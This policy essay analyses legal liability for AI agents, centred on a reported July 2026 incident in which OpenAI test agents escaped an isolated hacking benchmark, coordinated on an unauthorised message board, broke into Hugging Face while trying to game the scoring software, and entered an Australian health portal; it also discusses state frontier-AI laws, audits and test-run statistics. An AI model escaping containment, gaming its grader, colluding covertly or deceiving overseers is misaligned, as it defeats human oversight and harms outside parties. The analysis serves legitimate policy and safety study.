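An agent can fulfil every duty to the traveller and still harm other people. For example, it might get her a good deal by reserving a refundable room in each of twelve hotels, watching the prices, and cancelling eleven of the bookings at the last moment. If 10,000 travellers' agents do the same, they will hold 120,000 rooms and need only 10,000. Hotels lose money on rooms they could have sold, and other visitors can't find anywhere to stay.

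The draft protects platforms from some of this by letting the booking site limit the number of requests an agent makes, or charge for more. But the complaints procedure is open only to users, platforms and agents, so a hotel would have to argue that it counts as a user, and a visitor who found no room would have an even weaker case. An interagency working group would develop proposals to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes. Its remit covers harm to businesses and the government but doesn't mention members of the public.

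Some of the losses that agents cause to others don't justify restricting agents. If an agent ignores advertisements and finds a cheaper room, the more expensive hotel has simply lost a customer. Perplexity told Amazon that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A platform may dislike losing viewers for its ads, but consumer law doesn't usually guarantee anyone an audience. Security is a better objection, since every interface a platform has to open gives attackers another way in.

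The duty of loyalty looks most incomplete when an agent deceives others for its user's benefit. Suppose the agent falsely tells the hotel that the traveller is on her honeymoon, because this often gets guests a free upgrade. The lie benefits her and probably won't cause her any trouble. The draft prohibits foreseeable harm "to the user", so harm to the hotel matters mainly when it might lead to harm to her. The duty to act like a prudent person might forbid the lie, but that duty seems to concern how competently the agent works for her.

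Human fiduciaries have limits of this kind. A lawyer must be loyal to her client but may not lie to a court for him. Congress could add a similar limit to Warner's bill by prohibiting agents from deceiving the people they deal with or breaking the law for their users. An agent could still make the twelve reservations, since they would be honest and probably lawful. A separate Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses harm to outsiders, but MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes liability only for hacking, which would not compensate a hotel for empty rooms.

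## The Hugging Face break-in and who is liable for what an agent does

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. American law punishes people who break into computers, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had both built the agents and put them to work, so there was no customer to blame. Courts and legislators now have to decide what a company owes when its agents do something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose.

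### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through shared software, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and reached Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

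Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to noze's summary of their figures, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

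The agents seem to have been after a better score, and no person chose Hugging Face as the target in either Greenblatt's (2026) or Fortune's (2026) account. Greenblatt writes in his own summary of the investigation that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Fortune describes the agents as looking for the test's answers, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

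Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details. OpenAI found out that it was responsible because Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while responding to the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

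Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations about its agents' activity, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

### The warnings before the break-in

Liability for carelessness depends heavily on what OpenAI knew before July. According to its technical report, an agent tried to get around the block on internet access on 8 May because its task required files that it couldn't reach. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in the shared software.

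| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared software and scanned the internal network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
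| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the software down and blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | | Restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the messages by early July. American courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, which weakens this defence.

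OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues covers a longer period, starting on 26 June, but still leaves out May. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew in May therefore comes from the company itself, and a claimant would want its internal messages from that month.

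### Intentional access without an intention

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law Amazon used against Perplexity, only the break-in has to be intentional. Someone who breaks in on purpose can be guilty of an offence if they cause damage recklessly, and of a lesser offence if they cause it by accident.

In August, the appeals court treated Perplexity's shopping agent as its user's tool. By the same reasoning, OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face. That reasoning is harder to apply to OpenAI, because Perplexity's users wanted to be on Amazon's site, while OpenAI didn't want to be on Hugging Face's servers and didn't know for three days that it was there.

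A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI did intend its agents to hack something, but the intended targets were its own test machines, which it had every right to hack. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that would require evidence that OpenAI strongly suspected its agents would get out and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July, which suggests it was not doing this. Its decision to restart the tests on 7 July looks more like poor judgement than a plan to stay ignorant.

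Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under the Act, but they too must prove that the access was intentional. The Act expressly rules out civil claims for negligent software design. Congress presumably wanted to protect companies whose faulty programs let hackers in, and it is unlikely to have foreseen programs that do the hacking themselves.

State laws often have the same problem. California's computer-crime statute covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission, and Ohio has a similar law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) covers a Senate hearing on 30 September, where the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human defendants, could limit hacking law. He thought ordinary civil law would often work better.

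### Carelessness, defects and agency

Negligence fits the July facts best, because it doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses. It could argue that a careful company would have stopped the tests on 27 June, or at least kept them off after 5 July until it understood how the agents had taken over its software. OpenAI could answer that it closed the flaws it had found and that the agents then used one nobody knew about. Hugging Face could reply that after two escapes, OpenAI should have foreseen another, whatever route the agents took.

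It is harder to say what Hugging Face could recover. In many states, a claimant can't recover purely financial losses for negligence without an injury, property damage or a special relationship with the defendant. Much of the cost of a break-in is staff time, which is a purely financial loss. A contract claim might avoid this limit, since OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and people can break a contract without meaning to. OpenAI would probably object that its agents had used other customers' accounts.

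Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if the manufacturer was careful, but it mainly covers things that companies sell or distribute, and OpenAI had done neither with its research model. It would work better for a case in Australia that Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes, in which a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Courts are increasingly willing to treat AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would settle the point by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*,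 from Hawley's office.

Under agency law, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that this liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong. An AI agent working for a company has no legal duties, so it can't breach one. O'Keefe and colleagues would solve this by giving agents duties. Without such a change, lawyers treat the agent as an instrument, and the claimant has to show what the company itself did wrong.

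Treating agents as instruments still stops companies from shifting responsibility onto them. Contracts made by software can bind the company using it, which Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) traces to a federal law from 2000 on "electronic agents". A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm by itself, according to PYMNTS. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that reaches much the same conclusion for civil cases generally. But the person suing must still prove the rest of their claim, and the company can argue that it took reasonable care.

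| Legal route | What the claimant has to show | Main difficulty in the July case |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law | Intentional access without authorisation | OpenAI didn't intend its agents to enter Hugging Face |
| California's computer-crime law | Knowing access without permission | OpenAI didn't know at the time |
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused the loss | Financial losses alone may not count |
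| Product liability | A defective product that caused harm | OpenAI wasn't selling the research model |
| Agency law | A wrong by an employee or legal agent | Software is neither |
| Contract | A broken promise | The agents used other people's accounts |

### Two lawsuits and an FTC investigation

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is fighting the case, and has pointed to its technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back because it didn't meet the company's safety standards. Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI on the investigation, brought neither of the two suits that Dickinson Wright describes.

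LASST must show that the company acted "knowingly", but the court may first find that LASST isn't entitled to sue. The computer-crime law lets the owner or lessee of an affected computer or its data sue, and a private claimant under the competition law must have lost money or property. LASST, a nonprofit worried about AI safety, therefore needs to show that it was itself a victim. If the court rejects the case for this reason, it may never decide whether a company can "knowingly" access a computer through an agent it wasn't watching.

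Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, doesn't face this problem because he sues for the state. He has asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that would stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and from offering it to minors in the state. Most of this concerns consumer protection and has little to do with Hugging Face. The advertising claim probably has better prospects than the demand about new models, because a judge can decide far more easily whether an advertisement was misleading than whether guardrails are good enough for a frontier model.

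On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it. Ohm told the Senate that the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices could reach harm from AI agents. This power doesn't depend on a company's intentions, which is a big advantage over hacking law. For a first violation, though, the FTC usually gets an order requiring the company to change its conduct rather than a fine, and victims may receive nothing.

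### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on 1 October. It would change the federal hacking law so that prosecutors no longer have to prove that someone intended the break-in. As MeriTalk summarises it, a deployer (the bill says "operator") would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop such conduct.

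Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". Under current law, a first offender who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes at least $5,000 in losses can get up to five years in prison. If the senators use the same scale, an executive could face that sentence without intending a break-in. Prosecutors would also have to link a particular person to the failure, which may be hard when, as at OpenAI, the on-call staff saw the warning and the leaders didn't understand it.

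The deployer's rule doesn't make clear whether the deployer or the agent has to be reckless. People are reckless when they know about a serious risk and ignore it, and a court can't easily decide whether an agent did that. Hawley wrote in a *Washington Post* op-ed that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That version, which requires the user to be reckless, makes more sense. The man who wanted a place in the fitness class knowingly ran an agent, but he probably had no idea that it might hack a gym. He could be a criminal if the agent's recklessness were enough. If he has to be reckless himself, he is probably safe the first time, though he might not be if he sent the same agent back the following week.

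The developer's rule is clearer about knowledge. OpenAI was running a test to measure hacking ability, so it plainly knew that its agents might be able to hack. A developer that avoided such tests wouldn't escape the rule either, because "had reason to know" would cover a company that chose not to look. Otherwise, developers could avoid liability by not testing. Hawley has also described a stricter standard for prosecutors, under which the company must actually know what its agents can do. The choice of standard would matter little to OpenAI but a lot to a small firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model.

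Liability would then depend on what counts as "reasonable safeguards", which neither senator's account of the bill explains. OpenAI had isolated environments, monitoring software and people on call, and it blocked several routes after 5 July. But it had also switched off the safeguards that its public products have, because they would have defeated the purpose of the test. A jury might compare OpenAI with other developers, but a whole industry can be careless, and Anthropic's models also broke out during tests.

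Given what happened in July, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case under the bill than under current law. OpenAI knew about the ability, and the isolation had already failed. The trial would probably centre on the decision to resume the tests on 7 July. The outcome would still be uncertain, because a jury could decide that two days of repairs were a reasonable response to what OpenAI understood at the time, or that OpenAI should not have resumed the tests before finding out how the agents were communicating.

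Congress could reduce this uncertainty by listing a few minimum safeguards. For example, it could require a developer to stop a hacking test as soon as an agent reaches a system outside the test, and to have someone from outside the team approve the restart. An examiner could check that the developer did both. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop ExploitGym on 27 June, when its responders traced the activity on the internal network to the test. The list would go out of date, but Congress could keep the general duty as well, so that following the list wouldn't excuse a company that ignored an obvious new danger.

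Some people would go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury, and a new right for consumers to sue under the federal hacking law. In separate recommendations to Congress, LawAI proposed making developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, in the House, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a company's safeguards were reasonable. Limiting it to the worst harms seems a sensible compromise, but the ordinary rules would still apply to the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody was hurt.

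### Proving the cause in Italy and the EU

European lawmakers have focused more on proof. Italy's AI law of 2025 requires the government to write decrees that protect people harmed by AI, including rules on who has to prove what, and to take account of the EU AI Act's risk categories. Despite reports that Italy has adopted a presumption of causation, which would spare victims from proving exactly how a system caused their loss, the law doesn't contain one. A presumption would have to come from a decree, and how much it helped victims would depend on the decree's wording.

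The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does contain presumptions in the victim's favour. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

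This is much easier for someone whose agent deletes her family photographs than having to explain to a judge how a language model works. Hugging Face would get nothing from the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. The directive also doesn't cover data or property that people use exclusively for work. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI never released its research model, though a court might have to decide whether running it on internal tests counted as putting it into service.

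Causation was not the main problem in July, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each found the same stolen login details when they investigated. The cause is less certain in a May attack on the software registry RubyGems, which independent researchers have attributed to OpenAI's agents and which OpenAI says it is investigating. A presumption that a defect caused the damage doesn't help much when the victim can't prove whose agents they were. The agents' own records may not settle it either, because according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the METR and Redwood team examined had been spoofed.

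### Whether liability makes companies careful

Hawley defends his bill mainly as a deterrent. He told the Senate hearing that AI companies would pay more attention to how they trained their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did. This is plausible, but developers can use contracts to move the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI.

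Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of it causing $3 million in damage. The total expected damage is $3 million a year, and the developer could prevent it by spending $1 million to fix the model. If the developer has to pay for the damage, it will fix the model. If its contracts pass the cost to customers, each customer expects to lose only $300 a year and can't fix the model itself. Together, the customers ought to be willing to pay the developer for a safer agent, but they will do so only if they can tell that it is safer, and most businesses can't.

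Such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators, as PYMNTS notes. They also don't bind a stranger whose computer the agent has damaged, because she never signed one. She can sue the developer, which may then try to recover the money from its customer. If the customer is a small shop, the developer will probably end up paying most of it. The criminal part of the bill would still apply, because nobody can pass on a prison sentence by contract. In July there was no customer, so OpenAI had nobody to pass the cost to.

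Deterrence also fails when a company has less to lose than the harm it could cause, as it would under Scherer's certificates. For OpenAI, the more serious doubt is whether it needed a new law to make it careful, since it slowed development after the break-in with no liability bill in force. But it slowed only after the damage, and the warnings in May and June hadn't been enough. The threat of a lawsuit is most useful when such warnings arrive and an on-call engineer has to decide whether to stop an expensive test because of an odd alert.

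Critics fear that heavy liability would slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) warns of a chilling effect and compares the bill to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison fits a case in which a criminal tells an agent to hack a bank, but not the July break-in, in which no criminal directed the agent. That was more like a driverless car leaving its manufacturer's test track and crashing into a house.

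The bill is also meant to discourage some development. If OpenAI had delayed a test by a month to find out how its agents were communicating, the United States would have lost little in its race with China. A vague law could do more damage, because a small company might give up on a useful security agent if it couldn't tell which safeguards a jury would expect. That risk is a good reason to define the safeguards, but a much weaker reason to have no liability at all.

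Companies might also become less open. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes, which a prosecutor could use against it under the new law. Its lawyers would have good reason to advise against writing another. Congress could require incident reports but limit how prosecutors may use them, as long as victims could still obtain the underlying facts.

### An Australian portal and an American company

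In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists this one among several break-ins OpenAI has admitted, along with its agents' use of a German wiki as a hidden message board.

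Three months is a long time for a government not to know that someone else's agents have been in a health system. Officials who hear about a break-in the next day can check what the intruder saw and warn patients, but by September some of the logs may no longer exist. A company with lawyers and millions of customers can reasonably be expected to tell them, even though an ordinary hacker wouldn't.

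Australian criminal law can apply to someone abroad who breaks into a computer in Australia, so OpenAI's location doesn't by itself prevent a prosecution. Proving the offence is harder, because unauthorised access requires intention and knowledge in Australia too. Under an unusual rule, Australian courts can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, and prosecutors could try to argue that OpenAI tolerated escapes. They would still need to persuade a court that the agents' acts were the company's acts.

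Getting evidence would be slow. A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and demand documents within Australia, but it has no practical way to force an engineer in San Francisco to testify. Australian police could ask the US Department of Justice for help under the two countries' treaty on criminal investigations, but American officials would have to be willing to pursue a leading American AI company for a foreign government while their president opposes new restrictions on the industry.

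Privacy law may give Australia more leverage, because it applies to foreign companies that do business in the country and requires them to collect personal information by lawful and fair means. If the agents copied patients' details, the privacy regulator could demand documents and ask a court for a large penalty. American courts don't usually enforce another country's fines, but OpenAI would probably pay because it wants to keep selling to Australians. A developer with no Australian customers could ignore the process.

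Australia could also sue in an American court, where the federal hacking law lets government bodies claim for their losses, but it would face the same question about intention as Hugging Face. Hawley and Murphy's bill might help, but only American attorneys general would get the power to stop a developer, so Australia would have to persuade one of them to act. The Australian government can do more through its own purchasing. It could refuse to buy from any AI company that doesn't promise to report a break-in by its agents within, say, 72 hours. A company that broke the promise would be liable under an Australian contract, whatever its agents had intended.

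## State laws that require frontier developers to disclose and be audited

OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia that its agents had entered a government health portal. A purchasing contract can shorten that delay for one customer, but three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have set deadlines for developers in law. They require companies that train frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents. Illinois will also require the largest of these companies to hire an outside auditor every year. These laws require disclosure but don't require models to be aligned, so their value depends on what developers have to reveal and what an auditor can find out.

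### One template in three states

California's SB 53 was the first of these laws and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53's definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model will usually have no duties under any of the three laws.

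The laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
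- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The comparison with a human's crime is useful for regulating agents because it makes this definition depend mostly on what the model did. Federal hacking law is harder to apply because it requires establishing whether OpenAI intended its agents to break in.

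A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. The company chooses its own thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules give the company's lawyers a reason to keep its commitments vague. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a description "in detail", which California's law doesn't, and the difference could matter a good deal in court.

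In the table, SB 813 and AB 1405 are California laws about auditors, and the other three are about developers.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Auditors that want state recognition as verifiers | Anyone who audits the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law |
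| What they must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Nothing, but verifiers report yearly to the state | Nothing, but the state publishes their registration details |
| Incidents they must report | Four kinds, within 15 days of discovery | The same four, within 72 hours | The same four, within 72 hours | None | None |
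| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None | None |
| Who audits | No audit required | No audit required | An independent third party, every year | A recognised verifier, if a company chooses to hire one | Registered auditors only |
| From when | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit | The state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
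| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | Loss of recognition | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois start dates, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties. New York can also charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The statement names the company's main owners and three people officials can contact.

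These fines are small for frontier developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue, whereas the EU can fine a model provider 3% of its revenue. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

### The July break-in under these laws

All three states define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four kinds require serious harm: someone obtains a model's weights and a person dies or is injured, a loss of control kills or injures someone, or a catastrophic risk materializes. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

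OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion, so only deception could make the break-in reportable. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke agents into deceiving OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that getting around a block on internet access isn't deception, or that it didn't reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer decides whether to file a report, so it is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies.

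The deadlines also differ in when they start, not only in length. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened, even if its leaders haven't understood them. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the takeover of its shared software to the hacking test. If New York's law had been in force, and the takeover had counted as an incident, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

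The public might still have heard nothing, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From January 2027, California will publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year. A legislature that wanted to hear about events like July's could also require developers to report any incident in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission, whatever the damage. Developers would find that easier to recognise than a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

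### Auditors for a service few have to buy

New York's legislators wanted third-party audits, but the final act left out both the audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Illinois therefore became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

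The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version printed before final passage, would require the auditor to have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor would examine the company's internal controls and report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, including following its own framework. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

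In California, by contrast, SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, requires a state agency to decide whom to recognise as an "independent verification organization". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that no developer has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Scherer's certificate would have given a company much more protection, by replacing strict liability with negligence.

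AB 1405, signed the same day, bars unregistered auditors from the market starting in 2029. Its text, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), also requires auditors to describe in their reports how to fix each deficiency, where appropriate, and to disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. But SB 53 doesn't require audits, so frontier developers can still decline them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, expects that to change and told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

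It makes sense to set standards for auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. The timetable is less sensible, because developers will need auditors for Illinois in January 2028, a year before California has to open its register.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). As written, the accord goes further than California's or New York's laws, because neither state requires an external auditor.

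But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Illinois's attorney general can sue a company covered by the state's law if it skips its audit in 2028, whereas the White House can only criticize a company that skips its audit under the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would have to be willing to act against a company the president had just praised.

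The accord could still be useful if signatories hire auditors now, more than a year before Illinois requires it, because Illinois would benefit from their experience. The accord could also help opponents of the state laws, who can point to it as a national arrangement already in place.

### Who should make the rules

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law. It considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as filling the gap this left. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* recounts that Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation in December 2025, shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. A president can't repeal a state law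 by executive order, but his administration can challenge one in court or ask Congress to preempt it.

Supporters of preemption argue that state laws are costly and unfair. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers don't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine considers that the three states have already created a national standard in practice. Voters in other states, such as Texas, had no say in those laws. A single federal law would avoid this, and many of its supporters also fear that state rules will slow American companies while Chinese companies catch up.

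The states reply that there is no federal law to wait for. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Pritzker said at the signing, as quoted in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, likewise calls Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (2026). States can also try different approaches. If Illinois's audits turn out to add expense without reducing risk, other states can learn that without requiring audits themselves.

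The patchwork argument is weak against these three laws because they share whole paragraphs, and a company that reports within 72 hours and hires an auditor will satisfy most of what all three require. The argument would be much stronger if twenty states had each defined a frontier model differently. The argument about Texas is better, but it supports replacing the state laws with a federal one, not removing them without a replacement.

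Each law lets officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. California has itself used preemption, barring its cities and counties from passing their own laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York limited its act to models with a connection to the state, which MultiState thinks may help the act survive a legal challenge.

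### What clean test runs can prove

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company did what it promised. If a company promises in its framework to run 300 tests for sabotage before release, the auditor can confirm that it ran them. Whether 300 tests are enough is a separate question that can be answered fairly exactly.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if all *n* runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misconduct is about 3/*n*. A higher rate would have produced at least one bad run more than 95% of the time.

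The last column applies this to a developer with 50,000 agents at work, each doing one task.

| Clean test runs | Highest rate the tests leave open | Bad runs among 50,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002%, or one in 50,000 | 1 |

These are upper bounds, not estimates, so an agent that passes 300 tests may be perfectly safe, but the auditor can't tell it apart from one that would misbehave 500 times in this developer's next 50,000 tasks. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, which increases the number of runs needed to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 to about 47,000.

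Computers can easily do 30,000 runs, but somebody has to read the results. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours. The auditor could have another model read them, but if that model misses half of the misconduct, the true bound is twice as high.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Thirty thousand runs of the same task provide little evidence about other tasks. Agents also influence one another, as OpenAI's did in July. Testing those agents one at a time would have missed any effect of the messages between them.

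### Models that recognise a test

Even 30,000 varied, independent runs only measure how a model behaves in tests. The bound applies to real use if the model behaves the same way there, and there is good evidence that some models don't.

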